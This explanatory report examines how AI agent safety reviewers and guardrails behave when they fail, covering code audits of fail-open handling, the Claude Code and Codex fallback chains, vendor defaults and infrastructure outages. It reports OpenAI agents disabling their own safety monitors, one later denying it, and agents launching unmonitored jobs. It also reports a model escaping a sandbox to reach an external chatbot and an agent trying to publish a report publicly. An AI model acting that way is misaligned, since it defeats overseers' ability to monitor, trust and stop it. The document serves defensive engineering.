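Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, which may have favoured a guardrail running the same model. Seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the agent frameworks in the study. The results don't show how many of the 121 remaining failures reached a person, or whether a person could have fixed them. The results support allowing a couple of guided retries, but the final alert is untested.

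When the scanner's repair software reaches its limit, it should stop trying, leave the agent contained and keep uploads on hold until a person releases them. That person needs a record of the attempted repairs and a list of effects that the software couldn't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes marking such effects clearly on screen, so that users don't assume a rollback button can reverse everything. For the report agent, the list would name every file sent out unscanned and its recipients, so that somebody can contact them.

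## What source code and product documentation show about deployed systems

Most of the repair tools above are research prototypes. In deployed products, a few lines of error handling can determine what happens when a check returns no verdict. Those lines are public in open-source agents, and several companies document how their products behave.

### Missing requirements in 40 open-source agents

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Only some of these calls are safety checks, such as judging whether an action is allowed. In other calls, the model may be choosing a tool or summarising a conversation.

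Missing checks are hard to count because they leave no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues used four AI agents to identify them. The first described what each call was for without mentioning its existing checks. The second, which never saw the code, inferred from that description what the program should require. The third listed what the code enforced, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results of each step, in full or by sample, and made 17,428 judgments. The list of requirements is still partly a matter of opinion, and other reviewers might have drawn up a slightly different one.

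The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 requirements. Most calls (82%) had some code check both before the request and after the reply, but only 5.3% met all their requirements. An auditor who asked only whether each call had a check would therefore pass most of these systems. Programs tended to check a reply's format but not whether its content was acceptable.

Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of what they call fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems. In these cases, a program should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They also found 130 places where the code permitted exactly what a requirement forbade, and 57 of these were cases of fail-open handling.

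Not all of these 146 cases are broken safety checks. In one, a program called JARVIS treats any reply without the word "yes" as a decision not to use a tool. This is sloppy, but the same default would be cautious in a safety check.

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and expects "Yes." or "No." with a reason. It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. If the request to the model fails with an error, STORM rejects the topic. A developer who tested the check only by disconnecting the model would see it fail closed and think it was safe, missing that it fails open when the model returns something unexpected.

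### The policy check in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". Weng and colleagues found that the code returns "allow" if the reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails. Five of the function's six return points allow the call, and the check can block a call only if the model's reply is readable.

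The check turns every failure into an ordinary "allow", so two later guards that would have blocked the call on an error let it through. If the report agent worked this way, a scanner timeout would reach the gateway as a clean scan, and the gateway's fail-closed setting would have no effect.

Testing the two guards separately wouldn't reveal this, because each works as written. A developer would have to cut off the model, propose a forbidden action and see whether it runs. The fix is to give "no verdict" its own value and pass it on unchanged. Weng and colleagues similarly recommend that agent frameworks raise an error when a reply doesn't parse, so that every agent built on them gets the safer behaviour by default.

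A program can also ignore a safety check's decision when the check does respond. In Skyvern, an agent that operates websites, the policy engine denied a dangerous click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. A fallback chain doesn't help in this case because the check hasn't failed.

### How many of the gaps an attacker could use

Weng and colleagues also asked which gaps mattered for security. They called a gap exploitable if a bad value in a model's reply could reach code that would act on it without further checks. They then asked whether enforcing the missing requirement would have stopped or limited the attack.

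| Kind of gap | Gaps | Exploitable | Requirement would have broken or narrowed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| Running an action outside the set offered to the model | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Checking on the main path only | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| All kinds | 1,697 | 290 | 114 |

Fail-open handling is a fairly low priority for a developer worried about manipulated replies. Checking that the model chose a permitted action would prevent far more attacks.

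The figures are much less informative about outages. The attacks all began with a bad reply, caused by an attacker or by the model's own mistake, while an overloaded validator may return no reply. The study also excluded gaps that exist only under a non-default setting. That rule would exclude the Gemini CLI check, which is off by default, even though the people who turn it on rely on it. One gap in 146 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a missing verdict could lead to an unsafe action.

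### Claude Code's fallback chain

Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, has a long fallback chain. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents two ways of reviewing an action. Anthropic's server can review it within the request that produces the agent's next step, or Claude Code can send a separate request to a classifier model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows what happens when either method fails.

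| Problem | With a person present | With nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't review this session | Claude Code uses its own classifier requests | Same |
| The server reviews the session but gives no verdict | The action is denied, and the turn ends after ten such responses in a row | The action is denied, and the run ends with an error after ten in a row |
| The classifier is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | The action doesn't run | Same |
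| The classifier's reply is unreadable | The action doesn't run | Same |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | The user gets a permission prompt | The action doesn't run, but the agent continues |
| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session | The user gets permission prompts | The action doesn't run, but the agent continues |

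Most low-risk work, including reads and most edits in the project folder, skips the classifier, so an agent can keep drafting a report while the upload waits. By the expected-loss rule, this makes more sense than blocking everything.

The first two rows of the table are easy to confuse because a company's own network gateway can cause either. If the gateway strips out the request for a review, Claude Code switches to its own classifier. If it cuts off the response before the verdict arrives, Claude Code denies the action. Claude Code therefore uses its backup classifier when a server doesn't offer reviews, but not when a review fails. To use that classifier during an outage, a user has to change a setting and restart. Automatic failover might not help much, since both reviewers may depend on the same provider.

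When the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action and indicates whether one retry could help, according to Anthropic. It sometimes waits before letting the agent try again, and the limit of ten responses stops the turn if the failures continue. Versions before 2.1.280 denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could have kept retrying throughout an outage.

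In Claude Code versions before 2.1.216, an expired or replaced login token made every classifier request fail. Because auto mode failed closed, it denied every action it was supposed to check until something refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries once. A retry makes sense here because the program can identify the fault and correct it before trying again.

Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles over-long conversations. In May 2026, it documented that an unattended run would abort, because the conversation could only grow and so retrying couldn't succeed. By November, Claude Code skipped the action that needed review and let the run continue. The agent can then finish work that needs no review, but whoever started the run has to check whether it left anything out.

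When a conversation is too long for the classifier and a person is present, the system asks that person to approve the action. This lets work continue, but manual approval is a much weaker check than the classifier if users behave like Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. For the report upload, it would be safer to shorten the conversation and run the classifier again.

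The limits of three and 20 blocks are fixed, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Denials don't count towards these limits when a separate safety filter has refused the classifier's request. Otherwise, old content in the conversation could switch the session to manual approval even though the agent had proposed nothing risky.

Claude Code doesn't fail closed everywhere. When a helper agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads the final report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note telling the main agent to verify the work. This exception is reasonable because the report is only text and the main agent's later actions still go through the usual checks, but it relies on the main agent acting on the note.

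### When a fallback treats "no" as a fault

Companies can add their own policy check to Claude Code's requests. Until version 2.1.239, Claude Code could resend a request that the check had denied, sometimes to a backup model, before showing the user the denial. Anthropic now treats the denial as final because the denial concerns the request's content, not the model that receives it.

Any system with failover can mistakenly treat a denial as a failure. If the gateway's code moves to the backup scanner whenever the first scanner returns anything other than "allow", the backup, which may be weaker, could allow a report that the first scanner correctly denied. The gateway should use the backup only when the first scanner returns no verdict.

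If Anthropic's gateway for companies can't read its spending records, it blocks the request as a precaution and returns the message "spend limit unavailable". A customer who has reached the limit gets a different message, so an operator can see at once that the records need repair and that raising the limit won't help.

### Codex's fallback chain

Codex has a shorter chain. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a March 2026 change to its source code, made the automatic reviewer fail closed on a timeout, a failure to start, malformed output or any other error. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 if the provider offered it and otherwise on the agent's own model. Falling back to the agent's model keeps reviews available, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a model may be too lenient with work from a similar one.

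According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page from May 2026, an agent whose action is denied receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a substantially safer method; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

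These messages matter because a denial and a timeout call for different next steps. If the scanner denies a report, the agent should remove the customer data or ask the owner. If the scanner times out, the agent should leave the report unchanged and wait. An agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might delete harmless parts of the report to try to get it approved.

Codex also ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. In OpenAI's snapshot of internal use, the reviewer denied about 1% of requests. If denials were independent, the chance that three given requests in a row would all be denied would be about one in a million, so the limit should rarely interrupt ordinary work by chance. A run of denials more likely means that the agent keeps asking for the same thing.

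Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of three. If a timeout also resets it, an unreliable reviewer could let a persistent agent continue for longer, although the limit of ten in 50 would still apply. OpenAI describes no separate limit for repeated timeouts, whereas Claude Code has one for its server reviews.

A user can override a denial, but only for one exact action and one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which receives the user's approval as context and can still deny it. This protects against a user who approves something too quickly. An override also can't get an action through while the reviewer is down, so the user would have to switch to manual approval.

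### Defaults in other products

Vendors of add-on checks disagree about what should happen by default when a check fails. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, as of May 2026, DefenseClaw passes the prompts and tool calls of coding agents to a gateway for a policy decision. DefenseClaw lets the action run and prints a warning if the gateway is unreachable, has a server error, returns an unreadable answer, or returns an error indicating a problem with the request.

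Cisco reasons that stopping a developer's tool whenever the gateway restarts is worse than a short gap in monitoring. That is fair for a product that only monitors, but DefenseClaw can also block actions, so during a gap, actions it would have blocked can go through. The settings apply to a whole installation or command-line session, so an operator can't use them to let file reads continue while holding uploads.

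To make DefenseClaw fail closed, an operator has to change two settings, one for bad answers and one for an unreachable gateway. Cisco recommends changing only the first for what it calls "strict" production use by a single customer. A malformed answer would then block the report, but the report would still go out unscanned if the gateway were unreachable. Cisco recommends changing both only for regulated systems shared by several customers, and advises those operators to page someone as soon as the gateway goes down.

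*Fail Modes Guide*, a March 2026 page, describes a plugin with the opposite default. The plugin connects OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. When a scan fails because of a timeout, network fault or service error, the plugin blocks the message or tool call. It can also store a result that says "block", gives the reason as "scan-failure" and lists no detected threats. Later checks and anyone reading the record can tell that the block came from a failed scan and not from a detected threat. This avoids the problem in Gemini CLI, where a failed check looks the same as an ordinary verdict.

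The plugin does not allow failing closed in a mode where the agent's model chooses whether to scan. If the model skips the scan, no scan can fail and trigger the block, so the setting would give false reassurance. Ma and colleagues' agents often skipped protective steps even when everything worked, which is a strong reason for this rule.

API7's AISIX gateway has a more serious gap for the report agent. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, its November 2026 documentation, AISIX scans many kinds of traffic between applications and AI services but never scans files that pass through its file-upload and download routes, whatever failure setting the operator chooses. The usage record for an upload doesn't mark the missing scan either, so an operator could set every check to fail closed and still send out every report unscanned. The documentation recommends scanning files before they reach the gateway.

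AISIX is stricter with streamed responses. If a check that can block covers the response, AISIX holds the text until the check has run. By default, checks with an adjustable limit block a response larger than 262,144 bytes. On certain routes, AISIX rejects a response with no readable part, even when the operator has chosen to fail open. It reports this error as an unavailable guardrail rather than a policy violation.

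In AISIX, adding failover for a model can remove its safety check. An operator may attach a scanner to one model, then put that model in a group so that requests can go to another if it fails. Requests addressed to the group skip the model's scanner, even when AISIX sends them to that model and both the model and the scanner are working. To keep the check, the operator has to attach the scanner to the group as well.

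The next table compares these defaults with those of the cloud services described earlier.

| Product | Default when a check can't finish | A gap to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Block the action, or ask the user if the conversation is too long | Reports from helper agents arrive with only a warning |
| Codex Auto-review | Block the action | Actions inside the sandbox get no review |
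| Cisco DefenseClaw | Allow, with a warning | Blocking needs two separate settings |
| Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw | Block | Some logging and reminder functions have no fail-closed setting |
| AISIX, for over-long streamed text | Block | File routes get no scan at all |
| Google's agent platform with Model Armor | Continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable | Quota faults can behave differently from outages |
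| Microsoft's content filter, as of October 2024 | Complete the request unfiltered | The response still has the ordinary success code |

When a safety check stops responding, the two coding agents block by default, while the two large cloud platforms continue. A plausible reason is that a blocked coding agent can usually wait or try something else, whereas a cloud platform that blocked everything would take down its customers' applications. But the same platform may handle both casual chatbot conversations and an agent's payments, so a company can't assume that the vendor chose the default with the company's own actions in mind.

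### Differences between documentation and running systems

Documentation can be wrong about what a program does. The documentation for CodeWhale, one of the coding agents in Weng and colleagues' study, described a feature as "sandboxed", but the program ran a model's reply as Python code, with no approval and no sandbox, whenever the reply contained a certain marker. In one test, the model refused to run an attacker's code, but its explanation included the marker, so the program ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

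A setting can also have no effect. DefenseClaw still has an older "fail mode" setting for each coding agent, which defaults to "closed", but the scripts that enforce DefenseClaw's decisions don't read it. Cisco warns about this and labels the old settings in its editor, but an operator who sees only "closed" in a configuration file could still believe that an outage would block the agent's actions.

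Claude Code's response to an over-long conversation changed within six months, and its handling of missing server verdicts and denied requests changed too. If a company delays updates, its agent may not behave as the current documentation describes. The company should record the version it tested and repeat the test after each update.

Published figures also leave out how often the fallbacks run. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overreached, but they don't report how often it timed out or gave an unreadable reply. Without that rate, an operator can't tell whether a fail-closed reviewer would interrupt work once a year or several times a day, or how many people a manual fallback would need. The source code shows which path a failure would take, but not how often failures occur.

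An operator can test the path directly by sending a harmless file to a receiving service that the company controls. The operator should introduce one fault at a time by stopping the scanner, making it return an empty reply, using up its quota, letting its login expire, or sending a file that is too long. After each fault, the operator should check whether the file reached the receiving service, because the gateway's log may record a failed check as an approval.

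## Reports of outages that tested the fallbacks

A test with a harmless file tries one fault while everything else works, but in a real outage several faults can occur at once while thousands of users wait. Some operators publish accounts detailed enough to follow a fallback from its trigger to the changes made afterwards. These accounts show that a failure can happen and how it unfolded, but not how often it happens, because operators write up only a few cases. AWS lists seven public summaries between August 2019 and October 2025, about one a year, and operators rarely write up a failover that works.

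The best-documented cases come from driverless taxis, websites and cloud servers. These outages tested fallbacks that an agent's gateway might also use: queuing questions for people, blocking, and automated repair.

### Waymo's remote staff in a power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may still ask remote staff to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the delays added to the traffic jams. When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their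 depots in waves.

The same arrangement had coped with smaller outages. A single broken light affects one junction, so only a few cars send questions about it. During the power cut, cars all over the city sent questions at once. If one crossing in 20 had led to a question, 7,000 crossings would have produced 350 questions. Waymo doesn't give the actual number of questions, the size of its staff or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't calculate how many more people it would have needed.

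Waiting also did more harm than it would for a held report. A car that stops in a junction blocks other traffic, possibly including an ambulance, while a car parked at the kerb is much closer to a safe state. A system that queues requests from cars therefore needs a rule for getting them off the road when no answer comes, just as a half-finished password change needs to be completed or reversed.

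The power cut may also have affected the link to the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it knocked out cellular networks along with the traffic lights. If the link was affected, this was a common-cause failure, because the same fault created the questions and made them harder to answer. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much the network failures contributed to it.

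Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free the cars in front before those behind could move, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Agents can get stuck in the same way if one holds a lock on a shared file while it waits for approval, so a review queue should show which requests are holding up others.

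Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. It sent the fleet software updates with information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo described the requests as a precaution from its early days that it was now adapting to the size of its fleet. Reducing them makes more sense than employing a large staff for a rare emergency, but it also removes some human checks in unusual conditions. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without those checks, since staff may have confirmed some of the crossings.

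In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. This is a fair demand, because an earthquake could knock out the same traffic lights and also damage the roads. A car that had learned to act decisively in power cuts might then do so when it shouldn't.

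### A bot filter that took down websites

Cloudflare's network passes requests between websites and their visitors and filters out unwanted traffic. One of its filters, Bot Management, scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program. The filter reads the traits to check for, called features, from a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its machines.

According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on November 18, 2025 caused duplicate entries in the file that lists the features its bot filter uses. The filter normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past 200, and the code that loaded it could not recover from the error. On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, any request that depended on the filter ended in an error page.

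The system failed closed, apparently by accident. Cloudflare describes an unhandled error rather than a decision to take websites down whenever the bot filter fails. Other parts of the network responded differently to the outage.

| Part of the network | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer traffic software | Crashed on the oversized file | Visitors saw error pages |
| Older traffic software | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked many people |
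| Access, a login service | Refused most new logins but kept existing sessions | No one whose login failed reached the application |
| Email Security | Continued without one source of information about senders | Mail arrived, with less accurate spam detection |

The older software had the same kind of flaw as the Gemini CLI check, but in the opposite direction. It converted a missing score into an ordinary one, and the customers' own rules then acted on it. A rule that blocks low scores is triggered by a zero whether the score is real or the filter is broken.

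Access did better because it had already checked the people with open sessions, so they could continue while anyone starting a new session had to wait. The hour-long authorisations suggested earlier for agents would work the same way.

Engineers took a long time to find the cause. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first customer errors, but the team didn't focus on restoring an earlier version of the file until 13:37. For a while, some database machines produced good files and others bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down, and the team suspected an attack.

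That is a problem for the expected-loss rule, because the right choice can depend on whether someone caused the outage deliberately. If experienced engineers can't tell for two hours, an automatic rule won't have that information in the first 30 seconds. When an action is safe to allow only in an accidental outage, the gateway should assume the outage is deliberate until somebody has ruled that out.

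At 13:05, before they had found the cause, Cloudflare engineers moved Access and an important data store to the older traffic software, which had the same fault but did less damage. A backup that shares a fault can still help if its failure is less severe, but this depends on luck unless somebody has tested it. At 14:30, engineers sent a correct file to the whole network, and most traffic recovered. A backlog of login attempts, including retries, then overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 until Cloudflare added capacity at about 15:30.

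InfoQ (2026) reported that a second outage, on December 5, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for around 25 minutes. In both cases, a faulty change had reached the whole network almost instantly.

Cloudflare responded with a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it completed in spring 2026. If new configuration data is unreadable, the software keeps using the last version that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If no earlier version is available, the product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service would be better than none. Bot Management now fails open then, because Cloudflare would rather let some bots through than take websites offline.

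A report scanner could use the same order with a different last step. It can still scan today's report with yesterday's rules and will catch most of what it caught yesterday. If it has no usable rules, the gateway should hold the upload.

Under the plan, Cloudflare also now releases most configuration changes in stages, monitors the effects and reverses bad changes automatically. For Workers, its service for running customers' code, updates reach free customers first. Cloudflare triggered that process more than 50 times in one week, so unlike most emergency code, it is used regularly. Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it, which is plausible.

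Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of those products can lock out the people who have to repair them. It also created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. The operator of an agent's scanner needs a similar backup if staff must pass through the same gateway to repair the scanner. This backup should give access only to the repair tools, because otherwise it could also be used to send reports without a scan.

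### Automation that prolonged the AWS outage

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS entries automatically because there are hundreds of thousands of them. A program called the Planner writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres and apply the plans.

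Late on October 19, 2025, two Enactors interfered with each other in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence, with the letters A and B added here:

1. Enactor A confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Enactor B applied a much newer plan everywhere and started deleting old ones.
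3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the entry.

DynamoDB's main DNS entry now had no address, so new connections to it failed. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the automation couldn't fix them. The fault began at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had restored the DNS information by 2:25 AM.

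Enactor A had checked its plan only once, before the delay. ARGUS, the research system that guards an agent's sensitive actions, repeats its check immediately before each action to avoid this kind of error. AWS ran three Enactors to protect against the crash of any one of them, but having several also made this conflict possible.

Other services stayed down long after DynamoDB came back. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through short-lived records called leases, and many leases expired during the outage. When the management software tried to renew them, the work took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely matches the metastable failures described earlier, in which retries sustain an overload. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones normally. Engineers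 had no established recovery procedure. They limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, and all the leases were back at 5:28 AM, three hours after the original repair.

Then the health checks began to remove working equipment. AWS's load balancers spread requests over many servers, and a separate system tests the equipment and removes any that seems unhealthy. New servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. The system kept removing this equipment and returning it to service. The changing results overloaded the testing system, which delayed the tests and triggered automatic failover, which removed more capacity. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

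A gateway that tests its scanner over a faulty connection could make the same mistake and send every report to a weaker backup while the scanner is still working. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Similarly, a system with three copies of a scanner might let software remove one copy but require a person's approval to remove another.

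Repairs also went wrong in Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service. When credentials on a machine expired, Redshift's automation tried to replace the machine. EC2 couldn't supply new machines, so the repairs stalled halfway and left customers' databases unavailable. Engineers stopped the backlog of repairs from growing at 6:45 AM but didn't finish restoring the databases until 4:05 AM the following day, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB recovered. The automation should have confirmed that a replacement was ready before it made the old machine unavailable.

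A smaller failure, in AWS's Support Center, more closely resembles the failure of an agent's safety check. The Support Center switched to another region as planned, but it also depends on a system that supplies account information. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass that system if a request to it failed. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers, so the bypass didn't start and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A test that only disconnected the account system would have missed this problem. An operator testing a fallback should therefore make the safety check return wrong and malformed answers as well as none.

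During the Northern Virginia outage, some Redshift users in every AWS region couldn't run queries with their usual credentials for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in the Northern Virginia region. A company could likewise place its backup scanner on another continent and still lose it if the scanner depends on a login system in the region that fails.

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also planned to test EC2's recovery process and set a better limit on incoming work, based on queue length.

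### An agent whose upload failed

In a case from Anthropic similar to the report-upload example, an agent working inside the company tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to fall back to publishing the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer, denied the action and asked the user what to do next.

In this case the upload tool had failed but the reviewer was working. If the reviewer had been down too, auto mode would still have blocked the action, because it fails closed. A system that failed open would have let the agent publish the report. The risk of an unchecked action can rise during a wider outage even without an attacker, because agents whose normal tools have failed propose unusual alternatives.

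Limiting where a report may go reduces this risk, and Anthropic has added such rules to auto mode. For example, before the agent sends code to a shared repository, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

Anthropic chose this case as one of three successes to publish when it announced auto mode as a default, so the case doesn't show how often the reviewer misses a similar upload. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. If reviews had failed open there for a day, up to about one session in ten might have included an action that the reviewer would have stopped, though some denials are probably false alarms.

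### Disabled monitors at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One agent later denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may have followed other instructions too zealously, or they may have a particular tendency to avoid monitoring.

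Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reported that one of the cases began when a monitor stalled. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. Neither run stopped automatically. The silence would have looked like a run with no problems to the staff who should have been alerted. A test alert that staff expect at regular intervals would expose such a gap.

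Whatever the cause turns out to be, the agents shouldn't have been able to change their own monitors. OpenAI has updated its automatic reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable this monitoring.

OpenAI had also seen monitored agents launch new jobs with monitoring switched off. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reported that, to prevent this, OpenAI plans to terminate any agent workload that lacks a valid safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The plan would apply fail-safe defaults to whole jobs.

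The rule's strength depends on the standard for a valid case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an aspiration and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An approved case also can't show that a monitor is still working a week later. That would require the monitor to send a regular signal, like the one in the Simplex design, and the job to stop if the signal stops.

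### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

Another OpenAI incident, from September 2026, shows how a human reviewer and an automatic stop can each fail to back up the other. A research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. This led to confusion about whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

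Acknowledging an alert shows that somebody has seen it, but not that anybody has decided what to do. The screen should ask the reviewer to choose between stopping the job and letting it continue, and then confirm whether the job has stopped. If nobody chooses within a few minutes, the system should stop the job.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. It has a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the end of the model's output (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Control Room gives each job an ID, which the job sends with every request to a model. The software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. To stop a job, a monitoring system instructs Control Room to mark the ID as terminated, and the model software refuses further requests.

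The stop is enforced in the shared model software that handles nearly all requests from OpenAI's research jobs. This is a better place to enforce it than the jobs' own code, because there is only a small amount of shared software, while the jobs are numerous and change often. It also means an agent can't keep itself running by ignoring an instruction to stop.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. The cache works like a very short-lived certificate, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Until then, an agent could still upload a report after the decision to stop it. Stopping the model doesn't cancel a command that the agent has already started. Control Room can contain an agent, but a sensitive upload still needs a separate check before it starts.

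If Control Room goes down, the system denies every model request that depends on it. One fault could therefore halt research across the company, which is a serious drawback, but failing closed is more reasonable here than it would be for a customer-facing service because most research can wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitoring, so that if one safeguard fails, others remain in place. The September incident shows the need to test those layers together, because the run continued even though the monitor worked.

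None of these accounts describes a model provider's outage that took down an agent and its reviewer together. Such an outage might do less harm than it seems, because an agent whose model isn't running can't propose new actions, although commands it has already started may continue. An outage of the reviewer alone is more dangerous, and it can happen even with a single provider if the agent and the reviewer use different models or separate quotas. Operators should therefore test what happens when only the reviewer's model is unavailable.
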